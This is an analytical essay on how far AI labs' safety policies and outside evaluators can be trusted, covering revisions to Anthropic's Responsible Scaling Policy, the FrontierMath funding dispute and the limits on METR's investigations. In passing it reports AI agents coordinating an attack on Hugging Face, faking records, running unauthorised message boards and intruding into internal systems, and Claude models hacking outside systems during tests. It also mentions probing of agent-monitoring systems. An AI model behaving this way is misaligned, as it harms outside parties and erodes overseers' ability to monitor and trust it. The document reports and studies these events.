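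Anthropic's summary of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) left out an important footnote. It allowed that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had allowed a substantial loosening only to prevent an imminent global catastrophe, with a rogue state as the example of who might cause one, whereas under the footnote an ordinary competitor could be reason enough. Anthropic didn't hide the footnote, which was in the public text, but anyone who read only the summary would have missed the best clue to where the policy was going.

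### Claude Opus 4 and the missing definition

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. According to the changelog reproduced in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level ahead of time "would add unnecessary complexity". Anthropic promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its page of updates, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

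In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 precautions. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, found that under the 2023 policy Anthropic should have defined ASL-4 by then. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, he reported that the main version history did not flag the change to this requirement, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

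A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed what the levels meant. This was at best a partial answer, because in October 2024 Anthropic was still promising to produce ASL-4 thresholds. After the article came out, Anthropic added, correctly, that its current policy did define them. One threshold, for instance, was a model that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of ASL-4. Anthropic's 2023 announcement had gone further, committing the company to write the ASL-4 precautions before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it was leaving those for "a future update".

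Anthropic had done some of what it promised. One reader wondered whether it had technically broken its word, since it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 precautions and was applying them in case it did. The 2023 wording gives that argument little support, because the definition was due once the tests raised a warning, whether or not the company was sure what the warning meant. Anthropic's better defence is that it had withdrawn the promise, under its own rules, about seven weeks earlier. That is a fair legal point, but a promise gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it shortly before it falls due and call the change minor.

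The spokesperson denied that Anthropic can update the policy at any time. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it in consultation with the trust. Lovely noted that the trust seemed to be behind schedule. Time had reported that it would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in all. Lovely also disclosed that he had funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, which if anything would bias him in the company's favour.

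He gave the company credit for the rest of its conduct. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that Anthropic's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make a virus like COVID. The company couldn't rule this out, so it tightened security, added filters to detect dangerous biology, and offered rewards to people who found ways past them. This is the central commitment of the RSP, and Anthropic kept it at some cost while still unsure that it had to.

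Another change that month may have mattered more. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release of Opus 4. Since October 2024 the policy had exempted Anthropic from defending ASL-3 weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened the exemption to any sophisticated insider, defined as someone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic announced this as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". A reader who pointed it out under Lovely's article called it a quiet weakening of the security requirements, and Lovely agreed that it was a bigger retreat than the one he had written about.

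Anthropic reasoned that terrorists are more likely to get a model's knowledge by tricking the public version than by recruiting one of the few employees able to steal it. That seems right for amateurs trying to make bioweapons. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. But the change would have been easier to accept as routine if it had come six months earlier, or if Anthropic had explained it prominently when it released the model.

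### Version 3 drops the unilateral pause

Anthropic made the next big change publicly. When version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment of what had gone right and wrong with the old policy.

The RSP pushed Anthropic to build better filters, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

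But the thresholds had proved much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. Passing these tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, though, and a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no single company might be able to take the precautions needed at higher levels. A report by the think tank RAND describes the strictest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

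In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In place of the commitment to pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

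The revised policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for its own safety, and Anthropic must match them. The duty to delay doesn't apply in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

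In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He read the new document as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which works only if you already trust the company. After other readers told Anthropic that some of the wording was unclear, it amended the text in April 2026 to stress that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The clarification is useful, though any company is already free to stop its own work.

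Karnofsky's argument justifies only part of this revision. Anthropic learned from experience that its tests gave unclear results, and that is a good reason to change a policy. But it was already obvious in 2023, two and a half years earlier, that a company which pauses may fall behind its rivals. The promise impressed people because it meant accepting that risk, and a pledge to pause involves little sacrifice if it lapses when competitors keep going.

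In Anthropic's defence, it said openly that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the pledge before having to break it, and people who had relied on the pledge could at least find out. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. Those valuations show how much more a pause would have cost by then, but they can't prove that money caused the change, and the blog doesn't claim that it did.

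### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is based on a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic quantified in the 2025 version of the policy. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold a year, and improvements made after training another threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to progress in what AI can do. Doubling researchers' output doesn't meet it unless the models also improve twice as fast.

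In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at the company had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking from her reading of the assessment and the RSP that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

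On 10 November Anthropic agreed, telling investors in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

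Under the May 2025 policy this would have been a serious hurdle. Anthropic would have needed security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, "at minimum", and it expected to have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Under version 3.0 the same finding calls for a programme of work:

- ambitious research projects on security
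- records of all critical AI development inside the company, with AI searching them for signs of trouble
- systematic checks on how Claude behaves and what it is inclined to do
- better internal attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards
- risk reports that at least one disinterested outsider reviews

Anthropic has moved security against states to its list of recommendations for the industry. Its notices about versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change to these steps, except that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

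This work is useful, but Anthropic had already launched the security research by April 2026, seven months before it announced that it had met the threshold. The strict rule on outside review is also narrower than it looks. As Anthropic worded it in February, the rule applies only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can itself double the pace of progress, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 could. None of these steps required the company to slow down. It would have had to delay only in the two situations described above, and with OpenAI so close behind or ahead, it could hardly claim clear evidence that it had no competitor.

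Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had earlier answered for Anthropic's severance agreements, is now its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On 5 November he promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish new safety measures and its own analysis of the acceleration, including where it stood against the RSP. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

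Anthropic also has a strong reason to want the capability that the threshold covers. On TheZvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. When a company is trying to build a capability that its safety policy treats as dangerous, leaving the decision to the company's judgement requires a lot of trust.

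### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's answer

In October 2026, a few weeks before the filing, somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates AI companies, responded to the company's explanations by asking what Anthropic had become and listing nine things it had done. Dario Amodei replied publicly and at length. The table groups Calvin's items by Amodei's answer, as summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

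| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; massive use of computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for the industry to slow down |
| Version 3 of the RSP, without the unilateral pause; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside it, with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
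| A letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained why Claude had hacked outsiders, which Anthropic later walked back; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei thanked Calvin and said he thought something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism "basically every day". He called "strong antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society. But he thought Calvin had the balance wrong, and gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at high commercial cost.

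Amodei began with SB 53, the California law that makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic had supported it when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. He also cited the company's strict biological filters, its delay in releasing Claude Mythos, and his essay on AI policy, in which he wrote that Mythos had exposed very real risks to cybersecurity. Mowshowitz summarises the rest of the list as the company's clash with the Pentagon, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

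Mowshowitz accepts that these things cost Anthropic a lot. He doesn't suspect a scheme behind any of them, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company little choice. Amodei himself pointed out that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. Export controls, for example, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But it would be quite hard to explain all of them this way, and together they are decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety.

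Costly acts may not answer the complaint about the pause, because the reasoning about the silence of OpenAI's former staff applies to them too. A company that cares about safety is much more likely to pay for strict biological filters than one that doesn't, so the filters are good evidence that Anthropic cares. But a company that cares might still keep training a dangerous model while OpenAI carried on, because it thinks the world is safer with a careful company in front. If such a company is as likely to pay for the filters as one that would stop, the filters are no evidence of whether Anthropic would stop.

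Amodei's reply suggests that it is the second. He said that Anthropic's strategy is to raise standards across the industry by example, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. Most of the items on his list reduced Anthropic's revenue or political favour without affecting its place in the race. The delay to Mythos comes closest to the old promise, since the company held back a product for safety. But the 2023 policy also required Anthropic to stop training, and its researchers can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

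The biological filters do show that Anthropic takes its written policy at least somewhat seriously. It promised those precautions in 2023 and delivered them in 2025, before it was certain that it needed them. Anyone judging the company on its whole record, as Karnofsky recommends, should count that in its favour, but should also note that Anthropic withdrew the part of the policy that would have lost it the lead, while keeping the part it could carry out without other companies doing the same.

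In all three items that Amodei conceded, Anthropic was talking to the government or the public, and the mistake favoured its own commercial interest. This might be a pattern, or it might only reflect how Calvin chose his examples, since a critic has no reason to list the mistakes that hurt the company. Amodei's view, as Mowshowitz understands it, is that a company moving at the right speed will make some errors. That is reasonable, but outsiders still have to find them, and these came to light largely because of a leak and a persistent critic.

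## Epoch AI and METR: how independent the evaluators are

Leaks are rare, and an outside critic like Calvin can see only part of what a lab does. The community relies on evaluators, above all Epoch AI and METR, for regular checks on the frontier labs. Both are respected nonprofits that depend in some way on the companies they report on. The labs have paid for some of Epoch's work. METR refuses their money, but it can study unreleased models and internal records only if a company gives it access.

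### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a test of new and very hard mathematics problems, which it kept unpublished so that the answers could not appear in any AI model's training data. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems. The Decoder reported that on 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and advertised a score of 25.2% against a previous best of 2.0%.

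On the same day Epoch published a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. A month later a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. The mathematicians, more than 60 in all, had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into common online tools such as Overleaf. Because of these precautions, most people assumed the questions and answers would stay with Epoch.

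Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, but would get only the questions for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission only in time for the launch of o3.

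Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a comment under the contractor's post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying or what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was involved, but not which one. In a later statement, Epoch said the contract had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch didn't name the company, but Epoch was responsible for not telling all the mathematicians that an AI company was involved.

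OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders couldn't check it and companies often train on test data without noticing. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it had 20 experimental versions, each really able to solve 20% of problems like these. On a test of 300, chance alone would typically move a version's score by two or three percentage points, and the best of the 20 would probably get about 24%. OpenAI could then report 24% for a model that was no better than the rest. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a secret test is supposed to rule out the possibility.

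Some contributors may have had a deeper objection, that problems written to warn of dangerous progress could speed it up. Researchers who can run a hard test as often as they like can see which changes to a model work. One commenter who explained this worry didn't share it and thought FrontierMath was good for the world overall. But any contributors who did share it had lost the chance to refuse the work.

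Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on a set of problems OpenAI had never seen. He also said Epoch was still developing this set, though at least one reader had taken Besiroglu's comment to mean that it already existed. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%.

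That gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. Epoch also noted that OpenAI might have given its model more computing power per question, used better software around it, or run a different selection of problems. Still, for four months the only available score for o3 came from OpenAI, which both made the model and owned the test.

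These scores are now out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best result at about 10% at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), so the benchmark no longer distinguishes much between the leading models. Epoch has since begun a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of questions that mathematicians had not answered when Epoch chose them. Because there is no answer key for a sponsor to own, the collection avoids much of the old difficulty.

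Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and data access before they start, and to publish such arrangements. Epoch AI's *Funders* page suggests that Epoch took the promise seriously. It discloses that OpenAI commissioned two more pieces of FrontierMath work in 2026, an audit of the data and a verifier for the open problems, and it lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners.

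Most of Epoch's money seems to come from elsewhere. Its listed grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022 total about $47.8 million, nearly half of it awarded in October 2026. However, Epoch publishes amounts for its donors but not for its contracts with companies, so readers can't work out how much it would lose if OpenAI stopped being a client. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when investors are excited about the AI progress it measures. This is probably a minor conflict, and Epoch deserves credit for mentioning it.

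### METR's origins and money

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the team. It became a separate nonprofit as METR in December 2023, according to *Updates*, METR's dated list of announcements.

The same list includes a September 2023 post that called responsible scaling policies a promising way to reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy that month. METR therefore has an intellectual stake in the kind of policy it now helps check, although it has had longer than most to think about how such a policy could fail.

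METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but they do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR says on its home page that it uses this access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In one investigation, described below, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days, which is less than 1% of the new commitments. If OpenAI withdrew its credits, METR could buy some, but it would still depend on OpenAI for access to the company's internal records.

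If an evaluator refuses fees from a company, the company loses the most obvious way to punish it for being honest, but can still decline to invite it back.

METR also has to persuade the labs that their secrets are safe with it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to one of its accounts in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident revealed anything sensitive. It called both near-misses and spent more on security. A serious leak would hurt METR's independence as well as its reputation, because it would give every lab a defensible reason to share less with it.

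### What METR saw in 2026, and what it could publish

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported on the attack the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

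On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* covers both. One reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. The other, the *Independent Assessment*, examined how fast the company's models were improving. By then METR was also working inside the company under a separate arrangement, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes. The terms of the two reviews and the inside work varied a good deal.

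| | What METR could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | About 1,300 records of agents' work and a copy of their message board, over six days on site | Anything not already public |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, November | The public and private versions, and other internal data | Details that METR needed to give more exact estimates |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, November | Scores of unreleased models, data on computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Anything not already public |
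| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how models are built |

### The OpenAI incident

The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At least 7% of the records the investigators studied contained passages the agents had faked, though only in small tests. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident and given a conference talk about it, so the report mainly added detail and an outside view.

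The investigators had little control over which questions they could ask. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The agreement also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' intrusion into some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

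A month earlier, METR had published a proposal for fuller investigations. The Decoder reported that these would include tracing the misbehaviour to specific training runs and asking whether the developer's countermeasures would deal with the cause. METR thought an investigation on that scale could take weeks or months.

OpenAI seems to have been generous within the limits it set. The original plan was for two days, but after METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, supplied far more records and made nine researchers available to answer questions. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

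METR had so much material that it had to hand most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It admitted that these agents made mistakes and that it had to defer to them "to a substantial extent". About a tenth of the main set of records came from agents running the same model. OpenAI's technology was therefore both METR's main tool and part of what it was investigating, and nobody else had the data to repeat the work.

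The most useful sentence about METR's independence is in a footnote. The investigators wrote that they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their main conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, and it describes precisely how depending on access can affect what evaluators publish. Readers can believe every fact in the report and still wonder how it would have read if METR had not needed companies to invite it back.

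### The inquiry into Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test sessions after the attack on Hugging Face, and the fourth after discovering that it had missed some sessions.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR agreed to run an eight-week inquiry, which could be extended if both sides agreed. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. As written, these terms were much better than those of the arrangement with OpenAI, because METR could look for the wider pattern that OpenAI had ruled out of scope. In early November,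 METR's home page and list of updates still showed no report from the inquiry, so there were no findings by which to judge the terms.

CNA reports that the October arrangement went further. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access, and can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Earlier in the year, a company could strike out anything it had not already made public. Under the October terms, Anthropic can remove only a few listed kinds of material, which makes it much harder to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is confidential. But the agreement can't do much about the risk that evaluators may come to like the company's staff after sharing an office with them for months.

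### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own models since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. When METR announced the review, it warned that its methods would not have been robust to a company that tried to game them.

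METR was more critical of the next reports. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that AI might take over much of its research, and METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how much they used its models. METR thought the answers were almost useless as evidence of overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and METR had previously found that people are poor at answering such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

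METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in its August report that it did not believe its models had reached the point of doubling the pace of progress. In November, METR found that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding was clearly unwelcome, because it meant Anthropic had given the public too mild a picture of a risk that its own policy treats as serious. It also made METR's objection in May look well founded.

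METR doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately understating the figure, and the company's data were changing quickly. An October review of a different part of the August report was less damaging. Mowshowitz summarises METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also complains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to ask for an outside review and hadn't used it.

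### The redacted assessment

For the *Independent Assessment*, METR worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI that helped with the research, and said this number was also very uncertain.

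In informal polls on Slack, some of the company's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because they had put so little thought into their answers and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It relied more on benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate.

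Even those have limits, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to mark, where AI may improve faster than on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic also produced the scores, using an index it had adapted from one of Epoch's. METR, Epoch and Anthropic may therefore all seem to support the same conclusion, even though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this added little because he was looking at the same data.

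METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with METR's detailed description of the data it had seen. Mowshowitz explains that METR kept the right to say how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR's conclusions did depend on that material. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement inside METR, which readers have no way to assess.

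"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in the statement ETV Bharat printed. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to hide how the speed-up works, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic alone decide which details are sensitive, because outsiders may not be able to tell commercial secrets from embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

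It is unclear whether Anthropic wanted this finding. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, so the finding that his own company had sped up was awkward. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and many investors would be pleased to hear that its product was improving twice as fast. It had invited METR in, and its co-founder broadly agreed with the result. The assessment is valuable as information about AI, but the review of the August report is a better test of METR's independence, because in that review METR contradicted something Anthropic had published.

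### Is METR too close to the labs?

Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which relies on the New York Post for its facts, makes the charge most bluntly. It points out that Christiano was Amodei's colleague at OpenAI and once shared a house with him, that Barnes was close to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several others came from Oxford, where the movement has deep roots. It also cites Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, and concludes from these ties that METR is "not as independent as advertised".

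The tie to Christiano is real. Open Philanthropy disclosed it when explaining its OpenAI grant, and readers of METR's reports on Anthropic ought to know about it. Having studied at Oxford is not much of a conflict of interest. Blaze Media writes that such ties create opportunities for bias, fraud and corruption, but it gives no example of a finding that METR softened or left out. It published the article in mid-September, before METR reported on the August risk report or on Anthropic's rate of progress.

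METR's two critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence against the idea that it protects the company. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses. Cotra wrote publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold before the company said so. An evaluator protecting Anthropic might have published one of these criticisms to appear independent, but probably not all of them.

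Blaze Media's article hardly considers another kind of closeness, which is shared belief. METR's staff and Anthropic's founders come from a community that has long expected AI to transform the world, and people who share a belief may all be too quick to see it confirmed. This would lead METR to exaggerate the speed of progress, but the evidence in this case suggests otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but they changed their minds after seeing the data.

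The labs decide when METR comes in, what it may ask and what it may publish, and METR has admitted that its wish to be invited back affects what it writes. This is a stronger criticism than calling METR a captured evaluator, which would be unfair. Honest staff can't fix the problem on their own, and an evaluator with no personal ties to Anthropic would face it too.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

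Economists have tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

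The researchers picked 233 of the plants at random and changed four things about their audits. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool, so the plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold the money. They sent independent engineers to remeasure some of the same chimneys soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants continued under the old system.

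Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% did. Their readings often clustered just below the legal limit, as you would expect if the auditors were inventing them. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report that a dirty plant was clean. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters.

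The experiment shows how badly an audit can go wrong when a company picks the auditor and pays the fee. But it made all its changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment or the common pool, and how much from auditors' fear that an engineer would measure again. METR already refuses fees, so it has avoided most of the problem if payment was the main cause in Gujarat. But if the main cause was that nobody checked the auditors, METR's work is still vulnerable, because no second team has seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

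Copying the whole Gujarat scheme would be difficult. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare the results with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab's safeguards are good enough. Gujarat's regulator could demand audits, while METR needs a lab's invitation. Very few groups have the skill to do METR's work, and many of them share funders and friends. Choosing at random between METR and Redwood would not accomplish much, because they already lend each other staff.

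The repeat measurement would be easier to copy. Anthropic could show the unredacted *Independent Assessment* to a second group it had not chosen, and let that group publish a few sentences on whether it agreed, without revealing how the speed-up works. Epoch's 50 withheld problems do something similar on a small scale, by letting someone other than OpenAI measure OpenAI's models again.

### Public scorecards

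People who won't read a 100-page assessment can look at a scorecard, and the best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using public documents and an optional company questionnaire. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company did better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute has firm opinions, and its president, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic's proposals on SB 1047. Anthropic still came first, which is to the index's credit. But much of the panel's evidence is what companies write about themselves. OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power would have looked excellent on such a scorecard before anyone could check whether the company had kept it.

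## Money from admired donors: FTX and Anthropic's shareholders

METR can turn down a lab's fees, but it still needs donors, and many of the richest people who worry about AI made their money from AI companies. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders and staff had promised to give away far more money than the AI safety community has ever had. The community has relied on a sudden fortune before, but that money, from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted less than a year.

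### The Future Fund

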